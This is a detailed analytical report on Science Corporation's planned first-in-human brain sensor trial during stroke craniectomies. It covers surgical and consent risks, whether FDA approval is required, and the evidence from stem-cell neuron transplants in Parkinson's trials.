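BISC is probably the closest match to Science's sensor in size and form. It is a flexible chip less than 50 micrometres thick, with 65,536 electrodes covering 6.8 by 7.4 millimetres, and it can record from up to 1,024 of them at once. A unit worn outside the head powers the chip and collects its data without a cable. The published results come from animals. Kampto Neurotech plans to commercialise the chip, according to Neurotech Reports' *Columbia University Spinoff Raises Stakes in BCI Market*.

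In most experiments, the researchers used 256 electrodes spread across the whole array. They used recordings from an anaesthetised pig to identify, with 97.8% accuracy, which of five places on its body they had stimulated. Decoding a monkey's arm movements was harder. The predicted and actual wrist speeds had a correlation of 0.53, so the decoder accounted for only about 28% of the variation in speed.

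The best results came from a monkey's visual cortex. The monkey looked at striped patterns that changed every 50 milliseconds, and each recording gave about 2.27 bits of information about the angle of the stripes, or about 45 bits per second. This rate measures how well the chip could read what the monkey saw, so it isn't directly comparable to how fast a person controls a computer. The chip's map of the monkey's visual field barely changed between day 36 and day 62 after surgery.

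Even so, only about a third of the electrodes recorded a clear response to the stripes, mostly those over the primary visual area. The others lay a few millimetres away, over areas that respond less to such simple patterns. A sensor as small as Science's could miss an active area, so a recording with little activity would not necessarily mean the device had failed.

When the researchers examined a pig's brain five weeks after implantation, they found a mild immune reaction but no obvious damage under the chip. They also found a small injury near the chip's edge, probably from the strip they had used to slide the chip into place. Science's surgeon would work through a larger opening in the skull, which might make such an injury easier to avoid.

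### What the first recordings could prove

A convincing recording from Science's sensor would show brain activity where and when it is expected. If a patient moved a hand, for example, high-gamma power should rise more at electrodes over the hand area than elsewhere. The patient wouldn't need to be awake for every test. In operations on sleeping patients, surgeons stimulated a nerve in the arm and recorded the brain's response with Precision's array, according to the Neurocritical Care Society's *Brain-Computer Interfaces in Neurocritical Care* (2024). If Science's sensor recorded a response in the same test, that would be strong evidence that its electrodes, amplifiers and connections worked in a person.

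Good field potentials would be weaker evidence that the electronics were ready for the biohybrid implant, whose electrodes would have to record spikes from the grafted neurons touching them. In principle, capturing high gamma up to 150 cycles per second takes just over 300 measurements a second. BISC takes 33,900 a second from each of 256 channels to preserve the shape of spikes. Science might build the sensor to record that fast, but field potentials alone would not show that it could capture spikes, or that the design would still work with hundreds of thousands of electrodes.

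The recordings would provide almost no evidence about whether the living part of the implant works, because the sensor bypasses the grafted neurons and their synapses. It could produce excellent recordings even if every graft would later die. A gap under the chip or damaged cortex could also cause poor recordings, even if grafted neurons would have connected well.

The sensor could still help engineers design the later biohybrid implant, whose electrodes would pick up field potentials from the patient's cortex mixed with spikes from the graft. Recordings made without grafted neurons would show how strong those field potentials are in a human brain, which would help engineers separate them from the spikes. This would work only if the sensor's electrodes were similar in size and position to those in the finished implant, and Science has not said whether they are.

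## How would the sensor be tried during brain surgery?

The first person to receive the sensor could be a stroke patient having a craniectomy, according to The Next Web. In this operation, a surgeon removes part of the skull to make room for a swelling brain. A small chip would plausibly add little risk, but these patients are among the sickest in any hospital. Doctors would find it hard to tell whether the sensor had harmed them, and most could not give permission themselves.

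### Making room for a swollen brain

Most candidates would have a blockage in the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of one side of the brain. The tissue beyond the blockage dies and then swells, usually peaking between the second and fifth day. Because the skull can't expand, the swelling squeezes healthy brain tissue and can force it down onto the brainstem, which controls breathing. *Role of Decompressive Craniectomy in Ischemic Stroke* (Pallesen, Barlinn and Puetz, 2019) estimates that this happens to between 1% and 10% of people with such a blockage, and that about 80% of those affected die without surgery.

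Beez, Munoz-Bendix and colleagues (2019), in *Decompressive craniectomy for acute ischemic stroke*, describe a typical operation:

1. The patient lies face up with the head turned away from the damaged side. The surgeon makes a long curved cut that starts near the ear, then folds back the scalp and the muscle under it.
2. The surgeon drills holes in the skull and cuts between them to free a plate of bone at least 12 centimetres from front to back. Too small an opening can make things worse, because the brain bulges against the bone edges and may bleed.
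3. After taking away more bone low on the side of the head, the surgeon cuts the dura open, which gives the brain room to bulge outwards.
4. A patch goes over the exposed brain, and the surgeon closes the scalp without replacing the bone.

In one 11-year-old boy with dangerously high pressure in his skull, removing the bone lowered the pressure from 30 to 10 millimetres of mercury, and opening the dura lowered it to 5.

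The hospital freezes the bone or stores it under the skin of the patient's abdomen. Surgeons close the gap in the skull in a second operation, usually weeks or months later. About 30% of patients have a complication from that operation too.

American guidelines consider a craniectomy reasonable for people up to 60 who become less conscious within 48 hours of the stroke despite drug treatment, and allow doctors to consider it for older patients. Few people qualify. One French trial took almost four years to recruit 38 patients, although families also had to accept a random choice between surgery and no surgery. Beez and colleagues report that the operation became less common at their hospital once doctors began removing clots through the arteries. A single hospital might therefore wait some time for each suitable patient.

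### Survival and disability

The clearest figures come from three European trials, whose organisers pooled their results for 93 people aged 18 to 60. After a year, by Pallesen and colleagues' account, they were in the following condition:

| Condition after one year | Surgery (51 people) | No surgery (42 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Able to walk unaided | 22 | 9 |
| Unable to walk or attend to bodily needs unaided | 16 | 1 |
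| Bedridden, needing constant care | 2 | 2 |
| Dead | 11 | 30 |

Surgery cut deaths from 71% to 22%, but many of the extra survivors were severely disabled. Older patients do worse. In a German trial of people over 60, 43% of those who had surgery died within a year, compared with 76% of those who did not. Only 7% of the surgical group could walk unaided, and none could live independently.

Larger reviews agree that surgery improves survival. Cochrane's *Surgical decompression for people with severe brain swelling after stroke* covers nine trials with 513 patients and finds that surgery reduced the odds of death by 82%. Hu, Yang and Li (2026), in *Decompressive hemicraniectomy as a salvage therapy in the Neuro-ICU*, pooled 14 trials with 1,003 patients and found that surgery cut the risk of death at 12 months by more than half. They also report better function at six months, but the margin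 of error includes no improvement. They count some people who can't walk unaided as having a good outcome, and wrongly describe them as able to walk unaided.

Results outside trials can be worse. *Outcomes of decompressive craniectomy for malignant middle cerebral artery stroke* reports that 30% of 53 patients at a Brazilian teaching hospital died before discharge, and 40% had died by the last follow-up, typically after about 11 months.

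### Could a small trial detect harm?

There is much less evidence about surgical complications than about deaths. Beez and colleagues found comparable figures in only three trials, with 65 surgical patients. Two patients had bleeding, two had infections, two had problems with the fluid around the brain and eight had seizures. Seven of those eight were in a single trial of 20 patients, so the trials probably counted seizures differently. Cochrane could not analyse harms because the trials reported them so inconsistently. TheNNT's *Surgical Decompression for Space-Occupying Hemispheric Infarction* criticises another analysis, of 488 patients, for reporting no data on harms.

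Complication rates are higher in ordinary practice. *Primary decompressive craniectomy in patients with large intracerebral hematomas* includes a comparison group of 107 people who had a craniectomy after a stroke. The surgery caused complications in 29% of them: 16% had poor wound healing, 8% had bleeding and 6% had an infection.

If ten such patients received a completely harmless sensor, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one infection and a 57% chance of at least one bleed at these rates. About two of the ten would die within a year, even if all were under 60. It would also be hard to interpret the result if none of the ten got an infection, because there would be a 28% chance of that even if the sensor doubled the infection rate from 6% to 12%. A trial would need about 360 patients with the sensor and 360 without it to have a good chance of detecting such a doubling.

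The first few patients could reveal only common or very obvious harm. Doctors would have to judge each complication by where and when it happened. Bleeding directly under the sensor would be suspicious, while bleeding at the edge of the bone would probably be unrelated. Scans before and after placement would help, but swelling and dead tissue would change the scans whether or not the sensor caused harm.

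The surgery's already high risk doesn't make added risk more acceptable, either. One extra infection per 100 patients is the same amount of harm whether the operation already infects one or ten of them, and a person recovering from a massive stroke may be less able to survive an infection.

### Where the sensor would go, and for how long

The surgeon would most naturally place the sensor after opening the dura and before putting on the patch. The pressure has already fallen by then, so a recording should not delay the life-saving part of the operation. But it would keep the patient under anaesthetic for longer, with the brain exposed. The Johns Hopkins team took under 20 minutes to connect Precision's array and start decoding, which gives a rough idea of the extra time.

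Bleeding worries surgeons more here than in most planned operations. Beez and colleagues report that about 40% of these patients were already taking drugs that reduce clotting, and 45% had received treatment to dissolve the clot in their brain. Dead brain tissue also often bleeds on its own. A chip that scratched a small vessel on the cortex could do more damage in these patients than in people whose blood clots normally.

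The sensor's volume should hardly affect the pressure in the skull. A pea 8 millimetres across takes up about 0.27 millilitres, whereas the French trial admitted only people with more than 145 millilitres of damaged brain. Local pressure is a more realistic concern, because a brain that kept swelling after the operation could press against a hard edge. Even a thin device can cause a small injury, as Columbia's researchers found near the edge of their chip in a pig.

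Most of these risks depend on whether the surgeon takes the sensor out before closing the scalp. Neither The Next Web's account nor Hodak's announcement of Günel's appointment settles that, and Science has not made public:

- how many patients would take part;
- how long the sensor would stay on the brain;
- whether its signals would leave the head through a wire or wirelessly;
- what results would count as success.

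A recording that lasted only minutes would add little risk of infection. If the sensor stayed in for days, a wire through the skin would give bacteria a route towards the brain. A wireless sensor would avoid this but would need another way to get power. Doctors would also have to remove the sensor. They can usually pull out a thin, flexible electrode strip at the bedside, but a stiff chip might have to stay in until the operation that repairs the skull.

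Fluid could also spoil a longer recording. After a craniectomy for stroke, 20% to 80% of patients develop a pocket of fluid under the dura. Fluid beneath the sensor would lift the electrodes off the cortex, and a gap of even half a millimetre would weaken the signals a lot.

Science could easily set its measures of success too low. If ten patients had no obvious injury and the sensor recorded some electrical activity, the trial might look like a success, but it would provide little evidence about a device meant to stay in place for years. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) argues that no single test can establish long-term safety. It proposes following each person from before the implant until they stop using it, with medical examinations, scans, device checks and assessments of how the implant affects their life.

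### Electrode strips after a stroke

Surgeons have already left electrodes on the cortex of patients like these to detect spreading depolarisations. *Spreading depolarization in neurocritical care* describes these as waves that move across the brain's grey matter and almost completely discharge neurons and their support cells. The cells recover in healthy tissue, but in injured tissue the waves can starve cells of blood and enlarge the damaged area.

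The closest match to Science's plan is a University of New Mexico study that recruited ten people having a craniectomy for a large stroke, reported in *Spreading Depolarization as a Therapeutic Target in Severe Ischemic Stroke* (Chau, Davis and colleagues, 2022). After opening the dura, the surgeon laid a strip with six platinum electrodes on the cortex, aiming by eye for living tissue beside the dead area. The wire ran under the skin to recording equipment outside the head, and the patients continued to receive normal intensive care.

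The researchers reported no adverse events from the strips or the monitoring. But with only ten patients, the true complication rate could still be as high as about 26%.

Only five of the ten recordings were useful. The other five were flat or nearly flat, probably because the strips lay on dead tissue, even though the electrodes on such strips are usually about a centimetre apart, so each strip samples several centimetres of cortex. Science's pea-sized sensor would cover much less, so there is a serious risk that it would miss living tissue too. The surgeon might use a scan to choose a healthier spot, but much of the brain under a stroke craniectomy is dead or dying.

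A flat recording would also leave Science unsure whether the tissue or the device had failed. If a standard strip were placed next to the sensor, a signal on the strip alone would suggest a problem with the sensor. That comparison could still be misleading, because a spreading depolarisation temporarily silences the living tissue it crosses.

More safety evidence comes from patients with another condition, bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. The DISCHARGE-1 trial enrolled 205 of them at six German university hospitals between 2009 and 2018, and its researchers could analyse 180, according to *Spreading depolarization and angiographic spasm are separate mediators of delayed infarcts*. Surgeons placed the strips over living cortex. *Similarities in the Electrographic Patterns of Delayed Cerebral Infarction and Brain Death*, which favours this kind of monitoring, reports that repeated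 MRI scans in the trial showed no tissue injury from the strips. It adds that strips have caused no significant complications when surgeons followed the recommended technique, but it does not make this claim about electrode grids.

It is therefore reasonable to expect that a patient could tolerate a small, soft device on the cortex for days. But Science's chip has 520 electrodes in a compact shape, so it may behave more like a small, stiff grid than a strip.

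### The Michigan recording

In 2025, Paradromics, a BCI company in Texas, used a planned operation to make the first human recording with its Connexus implant. In *University of Michigan team leads first in-human recording*, Fromson describes how Matthew Willsey and Oren Sagher briefly placed the device during a temporal lobectomy, an operation that removes brain tissue causing epileptic seizures. The device is smaller than a dime and, unlike Science's sensor, pierces the cortex. It has 421 electrodes, each thinner than a hair.

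Stephen Ryu, the company's chief medical officer, said the procedure showed that surgeons could implant the device safely. One short placement can show that the technique works in an operating theatre, but not how often the device would cause harm or what would happen over months. Late that year, Paradromics obtained FDA approval for a separate trial of long-term use.

In epilepsy surgery, a surgeon can place the device on or in tissue that is about to be removed, so slight damage to it would not matter to the patient. A pathologist can then examine the tissue under a microscope. After a stroke craniectomy, the cortex stays in the patient, so researchers would have to rely on scans and symptoms.

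### When the patient cannot agree

Most of the craniectomy trials admitted only people whose consciousness was already reduced. Damage to the left side of the brain often takes away language too, and many patients are sedated after the operation. In Chau and colleagues' study, legally authorised representatives consented for all ten patients. US research rules allow this, and state law determines who may serve, usually a close relative.

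The relative would have to make two decisions within hours. The craniectomy may save the patient's life but may also leave them severely disabled. The sensor would help Science and perhaps future patients, but not this one. A frightened family could easily confuse the two decisions, or worry that refusing the research would affect the patient's care. That risk is greater because Günel, who The Next Web says will perform the surgery himself, is also Science's medical director. A doctor with no connection to the company should explain the study and ask for consent.

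US rules permit some emergency research without anyone's consent, but only if it might directly benefit the participant. As Science has described it, the sensor would not qualify.

There is a better case that electrode strips benefit the patient. One of the people in New Mexico had repeated spreading depolarisations while becoming less conscious, so the doctors gave the anaesthetic ketamine. The first dose was mistakenly tiny and had no effect. The next day the doctors corrected the error and gave four times the dose they had first intended, and the strip detected only one more depolarisation. At the last clinic visit, the patient could talk with family and eat without help, but still needed a wheelchair. A single case can't show that ketamine caused the recovery. Relatives would have a better reason to agree to Science's trial if its sensor could detect these depolarisations and pass the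 information to the treating doctors, but the company has not proposed this.

Surveys of survivors offer only limited reassurance. Beez and colleagues report that 60% to 80% of survivors or their carers said afterwards that they would have agreed to the craniectomy. A sizeable minority did not say this, even though the operation had probably saved the patient's life. The answers don't show whether people would agree to research with no medical benefit, and such surveys may leave out people who have lost their language.

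Some patients could decide for themselves whether to take part if researchers asked early enough. Pallesen and colleagues describe one who was alert until shortly before the scan that led to surgery, and roughly a third of patients who get worse from swelling deteriorate more than 48 hours after the stroke. Researchers could explain the sensor during that time and ask again if the patient recovered. Even so, a person who has just had a major stroke is poorly placed to judge whether to join an experiment.

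### The case for planned surgery

People having surgery to remove a brain tumour or treat epilepsy usually have days or weeks to think about a study, and most can decide for themselves. Some are awake for part of the surgery, so they can speak or move a hand while the sensor records. Their cortex isn't entirely healthy, but the surgeon can often find working tissue close to the problem area. Teams at Duke, Johns Hopkins and Michigan have all shown that a research recording can fit into a planned operation.

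If Science needs only a few minutes of data, planned surgery is the better choice in almost every way. A stroke craniectomy makes more sense if the sensor has to stay in for days, because the patient will already be monitored in intensive care and a surgeon will have to reopen the scalp later to repair the skull. But some people with epilepsy also spend days in hospital with electrodes on their brain while doctors look for the source of their seizures. They could test a longer placement too, and they could report any new symptoms and ask for the sensor to be removed.

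## Can the first trial go ahead without FDA approval?

Science can legally test its sensor without applying to the FDA if an institutional review board (IRB) agrees that the sensor is not a "significant-risk device" and the FDA does not step in. The case for that classification is reasonable if the surgeon removes the sensor before closing the wound, but weak if the sensor stays on the brain for weeks. Science has not said publicly which it plans to do.

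Press accounts differ on what the company claims. In TechCrunch's *Max Hodak's Science Corp. is preparing to place its first sensor* (2026), Science argues that the sensor poses no significant risk to patients. The Next Web limits the claim to patients "already undergoing major brain surgery". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because these patients would have their skulls opened whether or not they joined the study. But that accounts only for the risks of the operation itself. If the sensor tore a vessel on the cortex, the bleeding would be just as serious in someone who needed surgery anyway.

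### What makes a device "significant risk"?

US law generally bars companies from supplying an unapproved device for use in people. An investigational device exemption (IDE) allows this for research. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), a company that wants to test a significant-risk device must apply to the FDA for an IDE and wait for approval. A study of most other experimental devices counts as already having an approved IDE if the company carries out a shorter list of duties.

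The definition has four parts. A device is significant risk if it has the potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare, and:

1. the company intends it as an implant;
2. the company presents it as supporting or sustaining life;
3. its use is of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, or in otherwise preventing harm to health; or
4. it has that potential for some other reason.

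The fourth part covers any device with a potential for serious risk, which makes the first three almost redundant. The dispute is therefore about whether the sensor has that potential.

An implant, for this purpose, is a device that is placed in a natural or surgical cavity and meant to stay there for at least 30 days, though the FDA can count a shorter stay if it thinks public health requires it. The 30-day mark doesn't by itself decide whether a device is significant risk, because a sensor that stayed for 29 days could still qualify under the fourth part, and a harmless device could stay for a year without qualifying. In practice, the mark matters more than this suggests, because a longer stay gives an infection more time to develop, and a board would want good reasons for calling the device low risk.

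The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "serious risk". FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006) advises boards and companies on how to judge it. Harm is serious if it could threaten life, cause permanent damage or require treatment to prevent permanent damage. Boards should judge the proposed use of a device, not the device alone, and should include the risk of any procedure the study adds. This last point supports Science's case, since the craniectomy would happen anyway. However, the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices include implanted monitors of the pressure inside the skull, which often stay in for only days.

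### Who decides?

Science first gives the board a brief explanation of why the sensor is not a significant-risk device, which the board accepts or rejects. The board also decides whether the study can go ahead, and it can require changes first. It could agree with Science about the risk category and still reject the study, for example because the patients could not consent for themselves.

If the board finds that the risk is significant, Science has to apply to the FDA. It must also report the board's finding to the agency within five working days, which makes it harder to try one board after another until one agrees. The trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects, or earlier if the agency approves it. Preparing the application could take much longer, because the company would have to report all its earlier laboratory and animal tests, describe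 how it makes the sensor and analyse every risk that the study adds.

The FDA has the final say and can demand an application even after a board has accepted the company's argument. But nobody has to send the agency the plan beforehand, so it might not hear of a small study until something went wrong. That is less of a worry here, because the press has covered Science's plan since April 2026. The simplest way to settle the matter would be for Science or the board to ask the FDA to rule on the risk category alone, which takes far less work than a full application.

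Approval would be more convincing from a review board outside Yale, because a Yale board would be judging a study led by the chair of the university's neurosurgery department, who also works for the sponsor. FDA rules keep board members with a conflicting interest out of the decision, but they allow a university to review its own staff's research.

### What Science would still have to do

A trial on this route would still be regulated. Science would have to label the sensor as an investigational device, keep the board's approval throughout and make sure that the investigators obtained informed consent. It would also have to monitor the trial, keep records and submit reports. It could not promote the sensor, charge more than its costs or describe it as safe or effective for the use being tested. It also could not enrol patients without anyone's consent, because emergency research that does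 so always needs an FDA application.

If a patient suffered a serious harmful effect not anticipated in the trial plan, Science would have to investigate immediately and report the results to the FDA and the board within ten working days. If it concluded that the sensor posed an unreasonable risk, it would have to stop the affected part of the trial within five working days of reaching that conclusion, and no more than 15 working days after first hearing of the problem. It would then need permission from the board and the FDA to resume. Penn IRB's *Abbreviated IDE Requirements US* (2023) says that a company may have to apply for an IDE if it breaks these rules or if the risk proves higher than it first thought.

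These deadlines may protect stroke patients less than they seem to. An effect counts as unanticipated only if the plan did not already identify its nature, severity or frequency. Any sensible plan would mention bleeding and infection, which are common after a craniectomy. A bleed under the sensor might therefore trigger the deadlines only if it was more severe than the plan predicted, or if bleeds were more frequent, which a trial with ten patients could not reliably show. A board could close this gap by requiring doctors with no link to Science to review every bleed and infection.

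The public might learn little about the trial, because Science could finish it without publishing its plan or results. Penn IRB notes that small device feasibility studies do not have to appear on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials. Applying to the FDA for an investigational device exemption (IDE) would not change this, because the same exception would apply and the agency normally keeps an IDE confidential unless someone has already made it public.

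A trial that skipped the FDA would mainly lose an independent technical review before the first operation. A hospital board can call in a neurosurgeon or an engineer, but the FDA has staff whose job is to assess brain electrodes and who have seen confidential data from other companies. They might ask how warm the chip gets or what happens if its coating fails. A board could ask the same questions, but it would have less data to compare the answers with.

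### A few minutes or several weeks

The table applies the four parts of the definition to two possible versions of the trial. The sensor meets any of the first three only if it also has the potential for serious risk.

| Part of the definition | Surgeon removes the sensor before closing | Sensor stays in for weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | No, unless the FDA decides to count it as one | Yes, if the plan is for 30 days or more; the FDA could also count a shorter stay |
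| Life support | No | No |
| Important for diagnosis or treatment | No | No, unless doctors use its signals to guide care |
| Other potential for serious risk | Debatable | Probably yes |

In the short version of the trial, the surgeon could see most bleeding and treat it at once. A board might reasonably decide that a soft, smooth sensor adds no potential for serious harm, especially in a planned operation on someone whose blood clots normally. That would be harder to defend for a stroke patient who had just received clot-dissolving drugs.

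If the sensor stayed in, nobody could watch the tissue under it, and an infection could become life-threatening. That harm is serious under the FDA's guidance even if it is rare. If Science planned to leave the sensor in until the skull repair, it could remain there for more than 30 days, which would also make it an implant in the legal sense.

Science's case for going ahead without FDA approval is strongest if the sensor does nothing to help the patient. If doctors used it to detect spreading depolarisations and acted on the results, it would play a part in diagnosis and treatment, and the third part of the definition would become relevant. A false reading could lead doctors to give a drug the patient did not need, or to withhold one that might help.

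A board could approve the plan with limits, such as allowing only recordings that end before the surgeon closes the wound, or excluding patients with clotting problems. If Science later wanted to leave the sensor in, it would need a new decision, because the risk category depends on how the company uses the device.

### Precision's clearance

Precision Neuroscience's surface array is the closest device to Science's sensor that has an FDA decision. On 30 March 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared it for recording from and stimulating the brain's surface for less than 30 days. To get this type of clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Precision compared its array with the silicone strips and grids that Ad-Tech sells for mapping the brain.

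The two products are quite different in scale:

| Feature | Precision's array | Ad-Tech's electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contacts | 1,024 | 1 to 128 |
| Distance between contacts | 0.4 millimetres | 10 millimetres |
| Area | About 4 square centimetres | Up to 138 square centimetres |
| Main material | Polyimide film | Silicone |

Precision argued that having more electrodes does not by itself affect safety, and supported this with animal, electrical and biocompatibility tests. The FDA accepted that the array was equivalent. This helps Science because it suggests that 520 electrodes are not in themselves a safety problem.

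Science's sensor may not share other features of Precision's array. The part of Precision's array that sits on the brain is a thin film of passive electrodes, and its circuit board stays outside the body and contains no active electronics. Press accounts describe Science's sensor as a chip. If it has active circuits, the company would have to show that they do not heat the cortex or leak current into it. Precision's array also carries a warning against use in anyone the surgeon considers at risk of infection, which could exclude many of the stroke patients Science has in mind.

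The FDA cleared Precision's array, which has no wireless capability. According to MedTech Dive, Precision plans to use it in a BCI that is still in development. G-MedTech's *Precision Neuroscience Secures FDA Clearance for Breakthrough Brain-Computer Interface* overstates the decision, presenting it as the first clearance of a next-generation wireless BCI system. A hospital can now study the array for its cleared uses without an IDE, but Science cannot rely on that clearance for a different device.

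### What happened to similar studies

Researchers often test new surface arrays during surgery before the FDA has cleared or approved them for sale. According to G-MedTech, Precision had used its array in 37 patients by the time the FDA cleared it, in recordings that lasted hours. Each study needed either an approved IDE or a board's finding that the risk was not significant. Only studies that relied on a board's finding would be precedents for Science.

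The least favourable comparison for the company is a surface grid from UC San Diego. The university reports that the FDA approved an IDE for a trial of the grid, which surgeons will use only during operations to remove tumours or the source of seizures. The first phase will include 20 patients. The grid is flexible and about 6 micrometres thick, so it is probably gentler on the cortex than a chip. Since the grid still went through the FDA, it is harder to argue that Science's sensor obviously doesn't need to.

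The San Diego trial, however, is a "pivotal" study, the kind that companies and universities use to support an application to sell a device. It tests how well the grid can map healthy and diseased tissue, and surgeons could eventually rely on such maps when deciding what to cut out. A wrong map could lead them to remove healthy brain tissue, so the grid comes much closer to meeting the third part of the definition than a sensor whose recordings play no part in treatment. The San Diego team had also been recording from people since 2019, before this approval, but that does not show how the boards classified its earlier work.

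The brief Michigan recording with Paradromics's implant may be a better comparison for the short version of Science's trial, because it took place before the FDA approved Paradromics's long-term study. But that operation removed brain tissue, so some damage from the electrodes may have mattered less than it would after a stroke.

Science's rivals all took their long-term implants through the FDA. McBride (2021), in *Competitor to Elon Musk’s Neuralink beats it to FDA trial*, reported that the agency had given Synchron permission to test its implant in patients, and Neuralink received approval in 2023. These devices were meant to stay in the body well beyond 30 days, and a failure could cause serious harm. Their approvals are useful precedents for a permanent sensor but have little bearing on one removed after ten minutes.

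### How good is the company's argument?

No regulator, ethicist or lawyer appears to have commented publicly on Science's plan to skip the FDA. The closest thing to outside support is a comment by BCI expert Naveen Rao in Citeline's *Precision Neuroscience’s FDA Clearance For Core Component Of Brain Implant*, which describes Precision's technology as a safer option than arrays that pierce the cortex. That is probably true of Science's sensor too, but being safer than a Neuralink implant doesn't rule out serious harm.

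The company's best argument is that the sensor would add little risk to the surgery. The FDA's rules require a study plan to analyse the increased risks to participants, and most of the danger in a craniectomy would be there without the sensor. The sensor would not pierce the brain or deliver current, and no treatment would depend on its signals. Surgeons have laid electrodes on the cortex for decades. If Science can show a review board that its chip is smooth, cool and easy to remove, a recording of a few minutes could reasonably fall outside the significant-risk category.

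The best argument against going ahead without FDA approval is that the definition depends on the potential for serious harm, and Science has not published evidence that would rule this out. Results from other arrays are helpful but limited. Even if none of Precision's first 37 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. Those patients also had a thin film on their brains, and many were probably healthier than someone with a massive stroke. Science would be asking a board to accept a new chip in a fragile patient based largely on how different devices performed in other people.

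For a brief recording in planned surgery, the first argument seems stronger. In stroke patients the decision is much closer, and the board should see animal data on bleeding before it agrees. If the sensor is to stay in after the surgeon closes the wound, Science should apply to the FDA. The trial is not due to start before 2027, so the formal 30-day wait would be a minor delay.

### Decisions since April 2026

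By mid-November 2026, neither Science nor the press had reported an IRB or FDA decision on the sensor. BigGo Finance's *Science Corp Raises $400 Million at $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) mentions an FDA filing only for PRIMA.

The lack of public news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. Boards do not usually publish their decisions, and the FDA would not announce an IDE that Science had kept private. A board could have approved the trial, or the FDA could have told Science to apply for an IDE, without the public knowing.

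## What must be solved before living neurons are implanted in a person?

Science needs FDA permission to test the biohybrid implant in a person because the implant contains living cells. US law requires this for any experimental cell product, however low the risk, whereas the sensor might need only a hospital board's approval. Before a trial, Science also needs human neurons that it can produce in quantity, that a patient's immune system will tolerate, and that can grow through the membrane covering the brain. Surgeons have already put neurons made from stem cells into the brains of dozens of people, which provides evidence on some of these problems. There is much less evidence on other problems, such as how to remove the implant.

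### A supply of human neurons

The neurons in Science's mouse experiment came from embryos about two weeks after conception. The human equivalent would be fetal tissue, which surgeons began transplanting into people with Parkinson's disease in the 1980s. *Phase I/II trial of iPS-cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson’s disease* (Sawamoto, Doi and colleagues, 2025) notes that those transplants showed promise but caused complications and raised ethical concerns. One patient usually needed tissue from several fetuses, so no manufacturer could have made a standard product from this tissue.

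Stem cells solve the problem of quantity. Embryonic stem cells come from a human embryo four or five days after fertilisation. *Clinical trial highlights*, a review of cell trials in Parkinson's disease, explains that a single embryo can supply a line of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory, so a company can freeze a large stock and test samples from every batch. Induced pluripotent stem cells have the same abilities but are made by reprogramming ordinary adult cells. Science Corporation appears to use induced cells. In 2024, it said its cells came from a donor's fibroblast, a connective tissue cell, whose descendants it had been editing for two years.

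The company also said there was "no easy way to just print more" of these cells, because they had come through a long series of unlikely events. Freezing samples protects the line against accidents, but not against a dangerous mutation that every sample shares. If a late test found one, Science might have to repeat years of editing.

Human neurons also mature slowly. The mouse neurons were firing three weeks after surgery, but human cortical neurons usually need many months to reach a similar stage, even inside a mouse. A patient might therefore carry the implant for six months or a year before anyone could tell whether its neurons had connected properly.

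Science Corporation must also time its manufacturing so that the cells are old enough to have stopped dividing but young enough to survive and send out fibres. Parkinson's researchers transplant progenitors, young cells already committed to becoming a certain type of neuron, because they survive the operation better than mature neurons. But some progenitors still divide, and a well 10 micrometres wide has room for only one cell.

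The batch must also contain the right type of neuron. *A new dawn for Parkinson's disease* reports that the manufacturers for Sawamoto and colleagues' Kyoto trial sorted the cells by CORIN, a protein on the surface of the progenitors they wanted. That process makes dopamine neurons, so Science would need a different one for the cortex, and the mouse work offers little guidance on the best mixture. Brown and colleagues expected their cells to be mostly excitatory, because few inhibitory neurons have reached the cortex at that stage of a mouse's development. A layer of purely excitatory neurons on a human cortex could plausibly cause seizures. Adding inhibitory neurons might reduce that risk, but the company would then have to make two kinds of cell and control the ratio.

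### Stem-cell neurons already in people

The most advanced human trials are in Parkinson's disease, which destroys the neurons that supply dopamine to the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Surgeons inject progenitor cells into the putamen on both sides of the brain, where the cells are supposed to mature and release dopamine. *Nature* published two such trials together in 2025.

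*Phase I trial of hES cell-derived dopaminergic neurons for Parkinson's disease* (2025) reports results from 12 people in the United States and Canada who received bemdaneprocel, a frozen product that BlueRock Therapeutics makes from embryonic stem cells. Five received a low dose and seven received three times as much. The main measure of benefit was an examiner's score of movement problems, out of 132, taken while the patient was off medication. After a year, the average score had fallen by 8.6 points in the low-dose group and by 23 in the high-dose group. Patients usually notice a change of three to five points.

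Reviews disagree about side effects. *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* reports no adverse events related to the cells or the surgery. But *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy*, a 2026 review by the Kyoto team, lists seizures caused by the operation. The seizures stopped with two months of medication and did not return. The review also lists a serious COVID-19 infection and dyskinesia (involuntary movements) in two people in the low-dose group. The disagreement matters for Science because its surgeons would also work on the cortex, where many seizures start.

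In the Kyoto trial, seven people received progenitors made from a donor's reprogrammed cells. Sawamoto and colleagues followed them for two years and recorded 73 adverse events, none of them serious. Dyskinesia increased, probably in part because doctors generally kept patients on their usual dose of medication while the grafts added more dopamine. Of the six people whose movement the researchers assessed, four improved when off medication. The average gain was 9.5 points. Scans showed that the putamen took up 45% more of a tracer used to measure dopamine production. This is better evidence than the movement scores because a patient's hopes are less likely to affect it.

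A third trial is the most useful for judging the danger of immune-suppressing drugs. *Human embryonic stem cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson's disease* describes STEM-PD, in which eight people received cells and then took these drugs for a year. One died of a lung infection. The researchers attributed no serious adverse event to the cells and linked most of the risk to the drugs.

The doses in the table come from the Kyoto team's review and from *Stem cell treatments and Parkinson's disease*, a review of these and other trials.

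| Trial | People | Cells injected on each side | Immune-suppressing drugs | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bemdaneprocel (US and Canada) | 12 | 0.9 or 2.7 million | Basiliximab, steroids and tacrolimus; 12 months | Phase 3 trial against sham surgery |
| Kyoto (Japan) | 7 | 2.1–2.6 or 5.3–5.5 million | Tacrolimus | Conditional approval in Japan |
| STEM-PD (UK and Sweden) | 8 | 3.5 or 7.1 million | Basiliximab, tacrolimus, azathioprine and steroids; 12 months | Follow-up continuing to 36 months |

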